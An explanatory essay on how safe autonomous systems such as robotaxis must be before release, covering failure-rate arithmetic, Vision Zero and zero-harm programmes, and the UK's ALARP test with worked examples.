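# Zero failures or acceptable risk: how safe must autonomous systems be?

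## What has to be decided before an autonomous system is released?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person approving each step. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. Others include delivery drones, household robots that learn new tasks, and AI agents that operate software on someone's behalf. Any of these can hurt people or damage property, so someone has to decide that a system is safe enough before it is released. Usually the company that built it decides, often together with a regulator.

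The engineers and officials who approve autonomous systems decide how much risk they will accept, then look for evidence that the system stays within that limit, although governments and companies often describe the aim as no accidents at all. Driverless cars show this process most clearly because they can be compared with human drivers, whose safety record is documented in decades of crash statistics.

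### The terms

An automated driving system controls a driverless car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving such vehicles, defines this system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis: steering, braking, watching the road and responding to whatever turns up on it. The system only has to do this within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed it. These might be one part of one city, by day or night, but not in heavy rain. A claim that the system is safe covers only those conditions. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that while a human driver or pilot can judge when the weather has become too bad to go on, a car with no driver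 must itself detect that it has left its permitted conditions and then respond in a reasonably safe way.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The car industry divides hazards between two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, because the designers overlooked a situation or because the sensors and software were not good enough to handle it. For example, a car may fail to recognise a road worker in yellow who is directing traffic if the images used to train its vision system contained too few people in yellow clothes.

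The word "failure" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the EU rules, it means that a component has stopped doing its job. Statisticians who study road safety use it to mean a crash, an injury or a death, and they calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of these outcomes by the amount of use. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated these rates for American drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

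Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) breaks the probability down into how often the system does something dangerous, how much time it spends where that could hurt someone, and whether anyone can still prevent the accident. A car that brakes late for pedestrians poses almost no risk on an empty test track but considerable risk outside a school.

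The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which puts frequent scrapes and rare disasters on a single scale. But Koopman and Widen propose a definition under which a consequence can be bad enough to override everything else, however improbable it is. People also disagree about what counts as harm. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people, while an older and more general ISO guide, which Nolte and colleagues cite, includes damage to property and the environment.

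Inherent risk is the risk before any safety measures, and residual risk is what remains after all of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies both terms to the most advanced AI models. For a car on public roads, the residual risk never reaches zero. According to Nolte and colleagues, this is because developers cannot foresee every situation on the street, and they cannot make up for this with unlimited caution, since a car that stopped at every uncertainty would be useless for transport.

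Engineers and the general public can mean different things by "safe". In ordinary speech, and in the dictionaries that Nolte and colleagues consulted, a safe person is one who is not at risk. In the car industry's standards, safety is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable. Lawmakers sometimes use both meanings in the same regulation. Under one clause of Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, the authorities must revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Under another, a vehicle must not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk that is typical of local traffic. Under a third, the tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. Nolte and colleagues point out that the first clause, taken literally, would keep every autonomous vehicle off the road.

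The United Nations rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, UN News (2026) reported, which is a much weaker demand than no risk. To apply that requirement, somebody has to set an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much residual risk is low enough. Many criteria for cars rely on a human benchmark, either the crash rate of human drivers or a model of how a good driver would react. In the EU's 2022 text, risk is unreasonable when it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The draft of the UN rules set the level at a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). These two benchmarks differ because many manually driven vehicles have drunk or careless drivers.

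### Goal, criterion and evidence

Much confusion about safety comes from failing to distinguish between a goal, a criterion and the evidence. "No deaths on the roads" is a goal, and its best-known version is Vision Zero, a road safety policy that began in Sweden. A country can miss such a goal for decades and still sensibly pursue it. A criterion for release must be something a system can pass or fail today, such as "fewer deaths per mile than human drivers cause". Evidence is what shows that the system passes, such as test drives, simulations and crash records.

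Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how a manufacturer gets from one to the next under ISO 21448. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver does not. It occasionally brakes when it doesn't need to, and the car behind may hit the vehicle.

The manufacturer starts by choosing a benchmark, here the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Traffic statistics give the total distance that all vehicles cover in a year, M, and the number of rear-end collisions in that year, A. The average distance between collisions is then B = M/A. If drivers in a country cover 100 billion kilometres a year and have 50,000 rear-end collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. The criterion is that the feature must brake without cause no more than once in that distance, and the manufacturer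 may add a safety factor to make the rule stricter. Only then does the manufacturer choose a test and a validation target, the result that the test must produce, such as a certain distance on real roads with no more than a certain number of false alarms.

The order matters because the criterion stays the same whichever test the manufacturer picks. A critic can accept the benchmark of 2 million kilometres and still think the test drives were too short. More test driving would answer that objection, but it would not satisfy a critic who finds the test drives impeccable and the benchmark far too lenient.

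Before an autonomous system is released, the evidence for its safety can only be a prediction based on simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving. The record of how it performs in use comes later. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, complain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that people often confuse the prediction with the record. They describe twelve acceptance criteria, from cybersecurity to predicted collision rates, that Waymo applies before it approves a new version of its system. They leave out the numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore learn from the paper what kinds of test a Waymo release has to pass, but not how hard the tests are.

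Now take a statement from an invented robotaxi company:

> Our mission is a world without road deaths. Our cars are already safer than human drivers. They have driven 20 million miles without a single fatality, and they are ready for your city.

The first sentence states a goal, which implies nothing about this year's cars. The second is too vague to serve as a criterion, because it does not specify which drivers, whether "safer" refers to deaths, injuries or all crashes, or how large the margin has to be. The third gives evidence, but it contains the same number as the goal, zero, so a reader can easily conclude that the company has promised no deaths and is already keeping that promise. When somebody dies, the company then looks as if it has broken its word, although a death is compatible with cars that are much safer than human drivers. Whether 20 million miles without a death is good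 evidence of anything is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to answer.

### Failures at scale

Let p be the chance that a system fails in a single use. The chance that the use goes well is then 1 − p. If the uses do not affect one another, the chance that n of them in a row all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one failure:

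1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a car, each mile counts as one use. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, p is 0.0000000109. Over 100 million miles, the formula gives about a 66% chance of at least one death. A death isn't certain, even though the expected number is slightly above one, because that number is an average. If many fleets each drove that distance, about a third would have no deaths, somewhat more than a third would have exactly one, and the rest would have two or more.

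The choice of year hardly affects the result. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026), which lowers the 66% to 64%.

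The chance of at least one death depends on how far a fleet drives. The table gives that chance for a fleet at the 2013 human rate and for two safer fleets.

| Miles driven | Human rate (2013) | Ten times safer | A hundred times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 66% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 66% | 10% |
| 10 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 66% |

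Each column repeats the one to its left, one row further down. A system that is ten times safer than human drivers has the same chance of a death over a billion miles as they have over 100 million. When failures are rare, this chance depends only on the product of p and n, so a company that makes its cars ten times safer and then runs them ten times as far has the same chance of a first death as before.

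At the human rate, a fleet has about an 80% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, so the invented company's record now looks less impressive. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula in reverse to calculate how many miles without a failure would support a claim about safety. A company can also keep a literal promise of no deaths for quite a while just by staying small.

If a system ten times safer than the drivers of 2013 drove every mile that Americans drive, around 3,270 people would still die each year, about nine a day, but more than 29,000 deaths a year would be prevented. The system would have to be more than three million times safer than those drivers to bring the chance of even one death in a year below 1%. The US limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is also above zero, at one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems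 in Frontier AI Risk Management* quotes this limit as an example of an explicit criterion. At exactly that limit, the chance of at least one such failure in a billion flight hours is 63%.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that failures are independent. Betschinske and colleagues note the same assumptions in the standard statistical model for their braking example. Neither is quite true of a fleet that runs the same software in every car and gets regular updates. One fault can then make many cars fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped in a San Francisco street one evening, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. When failures cluster like this, the average failure rate can stay the same while the periods without failures get longer and the bad days get worse,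 so a long run without accidents is less reassuring than the formula implies.

Anyone who wants to put an autonomous system into wide use therefore has to choose between insisting on no failures, which at any large scale means never releasing it, and stating how much harm they will accept and how they will show that the system causes no more. The same choice applies to robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that nobody can fully align such robots with human values, and that designers should instead ask which lapses society could accept. Fatal failures in cars usually kill one or two people at a time. It is much less clear how to choose when a single failure might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

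## What does a promise of zero failures mean?

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament decided that, in the long run, nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. The policy, called Vision Zero, has since spread to many other countries and cities, and companies use similar language about building sites, steelworks and cars. But "zero" can mean a goal that people work towards, a description of a product, or a condition that a system must meet before anyone may use it. The first meaning is fairly easy to defend. Problems start when a company or government moves from it to one of the others.

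### Vision Zero and the Safe System

Older road safety policy tried to prevent all crashes, mostly by getting drivers to behave better. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* explains that accidents themselves are no longer the main problem, and that what matters is whether they lead to death or lifelong injury. For example, replacing traffic lights with a roundabout often leads to more collisions, but fewer people die because the cars are going more slowly. Vision Zero counts such a roundabout as a success, although it would be a failure if the goal were zero crashes.

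The policy also moved responsibility away from drivers. *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, describes the new division. Road users must follow the rules. If road users break the rules, or if people still get hurt, the "system designers", who plan, build and run the roads and vehicles, must make changes so that it doesn't happen again.

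This way of thinking is now called the Safe System approach. It starts from the fact that people make mistakes and that the human body can absorb only so much force. Designers therefore design around the force a person can survive. If they can't rule out a collision between a car and a pedestrian, they lower the speed until the pedestrian would survive it, soften the front of the car, or put a barrier between the two. They also try to strengthen every part of the system, so that when one part fails another still protects people.

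Roads would still need to allow for mistakes if cars drove themselves. The International Transport Forum calls the common claim that removing the driver would remove about 90% of crashes untested. The claim is based on investigators linking more than 90% of fatal crashes to human error, but they often do so simply because they found nothing wrong with the car or the road, and a confusing junction can cause a mistake that is recorded as the driver's. Pedestrians and cyclists will also keep making mistakes. Automated cars will make new ones, so the Forum wants roads that can absorb those too. For example, a low speed limit outside a school protects children from software faults as well as drunk drivers.

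The best-known American version also relies on much more than automated cars. *The Road to Zero*, a RAND study by Ecola, Popper and colleagues (2018), describes a United States in 2050 where traffic crashes still happen but nobody dies in them. At the time of the study, more than 100 Americans were dying on the roads every day. In the scenario, cars that largely drive themselves are widespread, engineers have redesigned roads to slow traffic in dangerous places, and ambulances and trauma surgeons reach victims faster. Ecola and colleagues also expect Americans to find road deaths less acceptable as they become rarer, which would make further safety rules easier to pass. This change in attitude also means that a car company could improve its safety record every year and still face more anger over each death.

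### How a goal turns into a promise

Since 2017 General Motors has advertised a future with "zero crashes, zero emissions and zero congestion". The slogan has no date, so nobody can show that the company has missed it. Volvo Cars was braver and set a date. RoadSafe's *Volvo Cars aim for Zero Accidents* (July 2008) reported that the company wanted to design cars that should not crash, and that it said nobody should be killed or injured in a Volvo by 2020. In a press release, Volvo Cars called the 2020 aim a "short-term target", and its head of safety strategy, Jan Ivarsson, said that zero was "the one and only solution for us".

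Volvo then softened the wording. Volvo Cars (2014) described a system that looks for collision-free escape routes as one of the final steps towards the 2020 vision, which by then covered only deaths and *serious* injuries. A Volvo spokesman later insisted that it was "not a target, it's a vision", according to CarAdvice's *Volvo’s ‘zero fatalities from 2020’ mission a vision, not a target*. The current version on the Volvo Cars website keeps the aim, drops the date and adds that the company is "not satisfied yet".

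Volvo's pledge was not only advertising. CarAdvice also quotes the company's figures showing that the risk of serious injury to someone who has an accident in one of its cars fell from 10% to 2% over about twenty years. Engineers can achieve a lot by working towards zero, but a carmaker doesn't control oncoming lorries or whether the owner is sober. Newspaper readers were unlikely to keep these limits in mind when they read of a "death-proof promise" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Volvo's 2020 pledge*.

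Nobody can prove the claim that a product will have zero failures, because even a long clean record may only mean that the fleet is small, and a single death would disprove it. The International Transport Forum would prefer that companies not compete on safety at all, and wants regulators and industry to agree on a uniform level of safety that every automated vehicle must reach. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, says that slogans such as "Robotaxis won't make stupid driving mistakes" and constant blaming of human drivers damage public trust. He wants companies to state their release criteria in advance and then track how well they meet them.

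Requiring zero harm on the road before release is worse still, because no car could meet that condition and waiting for near-perfect machines would itself lead to deaths. A regulator can sensibly demand zero failures in a fixed set of tests, for example that a car must stop for the dummy child in all 500 trials. But passing would not prove that the car always stops, because a car with a one in 1,000 chance of failing to stop in each trial would still pass about 61% of the time.

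### Is it rational to aim at something unreachable?

The argument for zero as a direction rests on three premises, and a critic can reject any one of them without the others.

The least controversial claim is that the number of road deaths depends on what society chooses. Governments set speed limits and decide which roads get a central barrier, and more people die when governments put journey times first. Society therefore accepts some road deaths in exchange for mobility, even if no minister ever explicitly approved them.

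The moral premise is that nobody may trade lives for convenience. Claes Tingvall, who led the team behind Vision Zero, wrote in 1997 that if a new road, car design or rule could save lives, society must always take the opportunity, unless something more cost-effective would bring the same benefit. Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, objects that we accept deaths from skiing and swimming because people choose those activities, and that driving is similar. Her objection is not very convincing when applied to pedestrians, or to drivers who have no other way to get to work. It is even less convincing for robotaxis, because the cyclists next to them never agreed to share the road with them.

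Elvebakk raises a better objection, that there may be little difference between wanting to cut serious accidents as far as possible and wanting to eradicate them. Either way, people can only do their best. The difference seems to be when the compromise happens. Governments usually choose a level of unemployment that fits their other aims and then make that level the goal. No police force aims for an optimal number of manslaughters, although every force has a limited budget and some killings go unsolved. Vision Zero treats road deaths like manslaughter. Officials still compromise, but they have to treat each compromise as temporary and revisit it when a better option appears.

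The remaining premise is that a goal can be useful even if nobody will ever reach it. In *Rational policy goals*, Rosencrantz (2006) tests this with four criteria from earlier work on goal-setting. A rational goal has to guide action, so it should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. "Approachable" means only that people can get closer to the goal, so justice and liberty qualify.

Vision Zero does well on approachability but less well on the other three criteria. It is precise about the direction and the end point, but it has no deadline, so it can never be too late to achieve it. Sweden added an interim target of halving annual deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007. In 2005 there were still 440, and Rosencrantz points out that a government that misses such a target can set an easier one. Progress is also hard to evaluate when deaths fall and serious injuries don't, as had happened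 in Sweden, because the goal doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. On motivation, psychologists have found that people may stop trying when a goal is too far from what they can manage, and Rosencrantz leaves open whether this applies here. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, conclude that the goal meets all four criteria "at least minimally" and is not irrational.

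This conclusion is modest, because a goal can pass these tests and still be worse than another goal, such as halving deaths every ten years. Swedish road deaths eventually fell to 223 in 2019, about 59% below the starting figure, but deaths also fell substantially in countries without such a policy, so it is hard to say how much the goal contributed. The defence also doesn't apply to release criteria, which have to be achievable and not just approachable.

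### Costs and hidden trade-offs

Suppose a city could prevent its last annual road death by spending €200 million a year, and its hospitals could save 20 people a year with the same money. If road safety always comes first, the city spends the money on the road and 19 more people die each year. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised this kind of objection in 1999. He also argued that expensive safety measures could raise mortality by making the whole country poorer. That argument is weaker, because money spent on crash barriers is income for whoever builds them, and national income is only loosely linked to length of life. The objection about the city's budget doesn't depend on it.

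Defenders of Vision Zero reply that nobody applies it so literally. If safety came before everything else, Sweden would have had to close its roads in 1997. It kept them open, so officials there still decide how much risk to accept, and the slogan makes that decision harder to see. Norway has the same goal. Its road safety officials and politicians could all support the goal while it stayed abstract, and conflicts appeared only when somebody proposed an actual measure.

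Something similar happened in Sweden. Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero*, followed the attempts between 1997 and 2009 to make system designers legally responsible for preventing serious injuries. Parliament had adopted the Vision Zero policy almost without dissent. The new law would have benefited all road users, but its costs would have fallen mainly on the bodies that run the roads, which resisted it. The government eventually rejected the proposal, so no general law enforced the ultimate responsibility for safety that the policy had given designers.

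A numerical limit on risk sounds worse than a vision of zero deaths, but it is much easier to challenge, because people can ask why it isn't half as high and what halving it would cost. That argument is difficult to have with someone who says that no death is acceptable and then approves a road on which people will die.

### Zero harm at work

For decades, industry has run programmes that aim for zero accidents, under names such as "Zero Harm", "Mission Zero" and "Target Zero", but the evidence both for and against their effectiveness is disappointing.

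The favourable evidence comes mostly from companies that chose to take part. OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, cites a study of 27 European companies with a "Zero Accident Vision", which found good safety communication and strong commitment in all of them. It also mentions an aluminium producer that adopted the approach and was recognised as the world's safest smelter. *Moving toward a Zero Injury Objective*, a paper on American construction, reports that many firms that talked about zero injuries had considerably better safety records than the industry as a whole. But firms that already care about safety are more likely to sign up, and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway.

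A project can also report zero injuries partly by luck. The Construction Industry Institute studied 59 American projects that averaged 1.95 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, and six reported none. At that average rate, a project of 100,000 hours, the smallest size in the study, has about a 38% chance of having no recordable injuries. But one of the six ran for nearly 500,000 hours, and the chance for a project that long is below 1%. That site was probably either much safer than average or less thorough in reporting injuries.

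Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty made a more direct comparison in *UK construction safety (2017)*. They took 20 of Britain's largest construction companies and judged from their websites which had a zero programme. They then compared accident records from 2011–12 to 2014–15. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, gives the results:

| | Zero programme | No zero programme |
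|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers were marginally more likely to have a serious accident with a "zero" contractor, but rightly urged caution about the finding. If the rates of 7 and 6 are rounded, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to about a third. Turnover is also a rough substitute for hours worked. All four deaths were in the zero group, which looks more striking, but this would happen about one time in nine if deaths simply followed turnover.

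Neucom mainly objects that a website shows what a company advertises, not what happens on its sites. One safety director admitted that his firm's version of zero harm was window dressing for clients. By Neucom's count, three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke, which had a "Mission Zero" but where courts found basic failures in safety management. Neucom would therefore count the company among those without a zero policy, which would leave one death among the zero firms and three among the rest. But if a company stops counting as a zero company once its safety management turns out to be bad, zero programmes will always look good. The study does show that adopting the slogan did not guarantee a better record.

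A zero target can also change what people report. If a worker cuts his hand a week before his crew is due a bonus for an injury-free year, he has a good reason to say he did it at home, and his workmates have a good reason to back him up. The University of Delaware's *Why Zero Injuries is a Bad Safety Goal* warns against tying bonuses to zero injuries because the reward can discourage people from working safely. *The corporate quest for zero accidents*, a case study of the Tata Steel works at IJmuiden in the Netherlands, found that several managers insisted on punishing unsafe behaviour, although the company was supposed to look for the root causes of unsafe situations rather than someone to blame. Workers who expect punishment will be slower to mention near misses, which a company needs to hear about to find out what is about to go wrong.

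Even an honest count of zero minor injuries may be a poor guide to the risk of the worst accidents. In the United States, the rate of recordable injuries has declined while the rate of deaths at work has hardly moved for over a decade, according to *Safety in the Boardroom* by CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado Boulder. About 14 workers still die each day. Minor injuries and deaths often have different causes. A nuclear plant can have dry floors and careful welders and still be badly prepared for a meltdown. Similarly, a robotaxi company that has eliminated scraped bumpers has not shown that its cars won't kill anyone.

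None of this shows whether zero programmes reduce injuries. They may well do so where managers treat zero as a process and not a target, as Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) recommend in *Vision Zero*. Sherratt (2014) notes in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* that the same slogan may inspire some workers and put off others, who think zero is unattainable in a dangerous trade.

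### Admitting that the cars are not perfect

At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Tekedra Mawakana, the co-chief executive of Waymo, the question that zero slogans are designed to avoid. If robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash, would society accept a death potentially caused by a robot? "I think that society will," Mawakana answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She said that the cars were "not perfection", and that people at Waymo talk about when such a crash will happen, not whether, and plan for it.

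The headline left out Korosec's condition that total deaths had fallen, and without it Mawakana's remark sounds much more callous. The remark is consistent with what engineers know about residual risk, and it is more honest than a promise of zero failures. But she was also making a prediction about the public, and her company depends on that prediction coming true. She added that society should hold companies to a high enough bar, but she did not say how high.

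A year later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them had driven into a closed construction zone, though nobody was hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on what people expect of the technology. "You get in it, you expect it to work perfectly," Reimer said. "We shouldn't." He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the limits of their cars, including how much they rely on remote staff, and by promising less than they deliver.

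Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but says that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even on the loosest reading of that phrase, regulators could check whether robotaxis meet the standard, something they could not do with a promise of zero failures.

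## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require?

British safety law has long required companies to reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to promise zero risk. A risk meets this standard when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 says "so far as is reasonably practicable" instead, and UK government guidance for the nuclear industry treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

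The main guide to ALARP comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. When the guide came out, Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

### The coal mine case

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

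Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. If these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, the owner may leave things as they are. The Coal Board lost because it had not done this weighing. It had to shore up only the roadways that required it, but it had never worked out which those were.

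The judgment favours safety in two ways. The company has to prove its case, and it can't do so just by showing that a precaution costs somewhat more than it is worth.

### The three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations is tolerable. He thought they should be based on public opinion. HSE published the guidelines in 1988, and its 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, extended the approach to other industries. The guide sorts activities into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a year.

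| Band | Workers | Public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Change or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

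The bands' upper limit protects individuals, because nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much everyone else gains. Below that limit, companies compare costs with benefits. Cost-benefit analysis alone has no such limit, so it could justify exposing a few people to enormous danger if enough others benefited.

HSE admits that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000, the chance of being killed at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. HSE also calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, but industry often treats them as more than guidelines. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the results.

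A very low average risk doesn't always rule out further action either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, a risk within the lowest band. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants faced a much higher risk than average and had little say in it.

### A worked example

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. HSE expects companies to start from established good practice, such as putting a guard on a machine, and assumes that whoever set the standard has already weighed the costs. When good practice is missing or out of date, as is common with a new technology, companies need to do the calculation themselves.

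UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, gives the formula. A company can reject a safety measure if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, the number of pounds that a company must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis in a city of 500,000 people, and expects them to kill five pedestrians over the next ten years. A thermal camera on every car would reduce that to three. The cameras would cost £5 million, after subtracting savings on repairs.

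To compare the two, the company needs a value for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, not that £1 million is the price of anyone's life. Ignoring injuries, the benefit of the cameras is therefore 2 × £1 million = £2 million, and the ratio of costs to benefits is 2.5.

| Disproportion factor | Most the company has to spend | Must it buy the cameras? |
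|---|---|---|
| 1 (parity) | £2 million | No |
| 2 | £4 million | No |
| 3 | £6 million | Yes |
| 10 | £20 million | Yes |

Discounting the future benefits at 1.5% a year, the effective rate in HSE's online guidance, would reduce them by about 8% and change none of these answers. The choice of disproportion factor matters far more. HSE has no formula for choosing it, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

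In the invented city, an average resident has a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by one of these cars. Because this risk is low, the factor is 2 and the company can refuse to buy the cameras. If the same fleet worked only in a district of 10,000 people and killed the same number of people each year, each resident's annual risk would be 1 in 20,000, not far below the upper limit. The factor would then be near 10, and the company would have to buy the cameras, although they would cost the same and save the same number of lives.

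### Who decides what is gross?

The company makes the first calculation, and it has an interest in finding that precautions are expensive and save few people. HSE tries to limit this bias. A company may not count the price of a deluxe device if a standard one would do, and it should show how the answer changes when its assumptions change. It may not use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing good practice. Neither HSE nor the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers whether a company can afford a measure. If they did, a struggling robotaxi firm could run more dangerous cars than a rich one. If the company and the regulator still disagree, a court decides.

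This leaves a lot of room for argument. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers complained that a culture of risk aversion had stretched ALARP beyond what is proportionate. Their example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The term needs a definition, since the same document describes the test back to front, as if the benefit had to be in proportion to the cost.

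A government taskforce had gone further in 2025, proposing that measures need only be "proportionate". The law firm Burges Salmon traces this proposal to a 2011 case, *Baker v Quantum*, in which a judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. If courts took "proportionate" to mean parity between cost and benefit, the robotaxi company could refuse the cameras even in the small district.

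Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms are based on assumption and play down safety risks. The reforms are also late. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a count by the Centre for British Progress that found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by the end of September.

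Leaving "gross" vague makes sense because a company should pay more to remove a high risk than a low one. But an acceptance criterion is supposed to be fixed in advance, and ALARP fixes only the limits of the bands. A company can't be sure it has done enough until a regulator or judge agrees.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A chemical plant may pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one accident. Regulators use FN-curves to address this. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes downwards, so that larger disasters have to be rarer.

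HSE fixed one point on this line by treating an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year at a single major industrial site. A common way to extend the limit is to keep F × N constant, so an accident that kills at least 500 must be ten times rarer, at 1 in 50,000 a year. The Dutch guideline for chemical sites uses a steeper line, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The steeper slope reflects the view that one accident with 500 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 50 each.

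The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes more from politics than from science. Investigators estimated the risk from the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE then turned that judgement into a general limit, but it warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

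HSE is stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk would be above 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public, because turning down a plan costs much less than rebuilding a plant. By the same logic, a regulator could set stricter requirements for driverless cars before they arrive than after a city depends on them.

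Cars rarely kill more than a few people at a time, so these curves have mattered little for road safety. A common-cause failure could change that. If a faulty update made hundreds of robotaxis run red lights on the same morning, 50 people might die in 50 separate crashes, and HSE's limit doesn't specify whether that would count as one event. The same kind of curve has been suggested for advanced AI, where the worst accidents could be far larger.

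### Rules that leave out cost

Railway engineers have two well-known alternatives to ALARP. One is the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new rail system to carry no more total risk than a comparable system already in use. Engineers don't need to put a value on a life, and they may accept more risk in one part of the system if they remove at least as much elsewhere. But the rule only works if there is a comparable system to replace, and it allows engineers to stop once they have matched the old system, even if another improvement would cost almost nothing. Positive risk balance, which compares automated cars with human drivers, is a similar rule.

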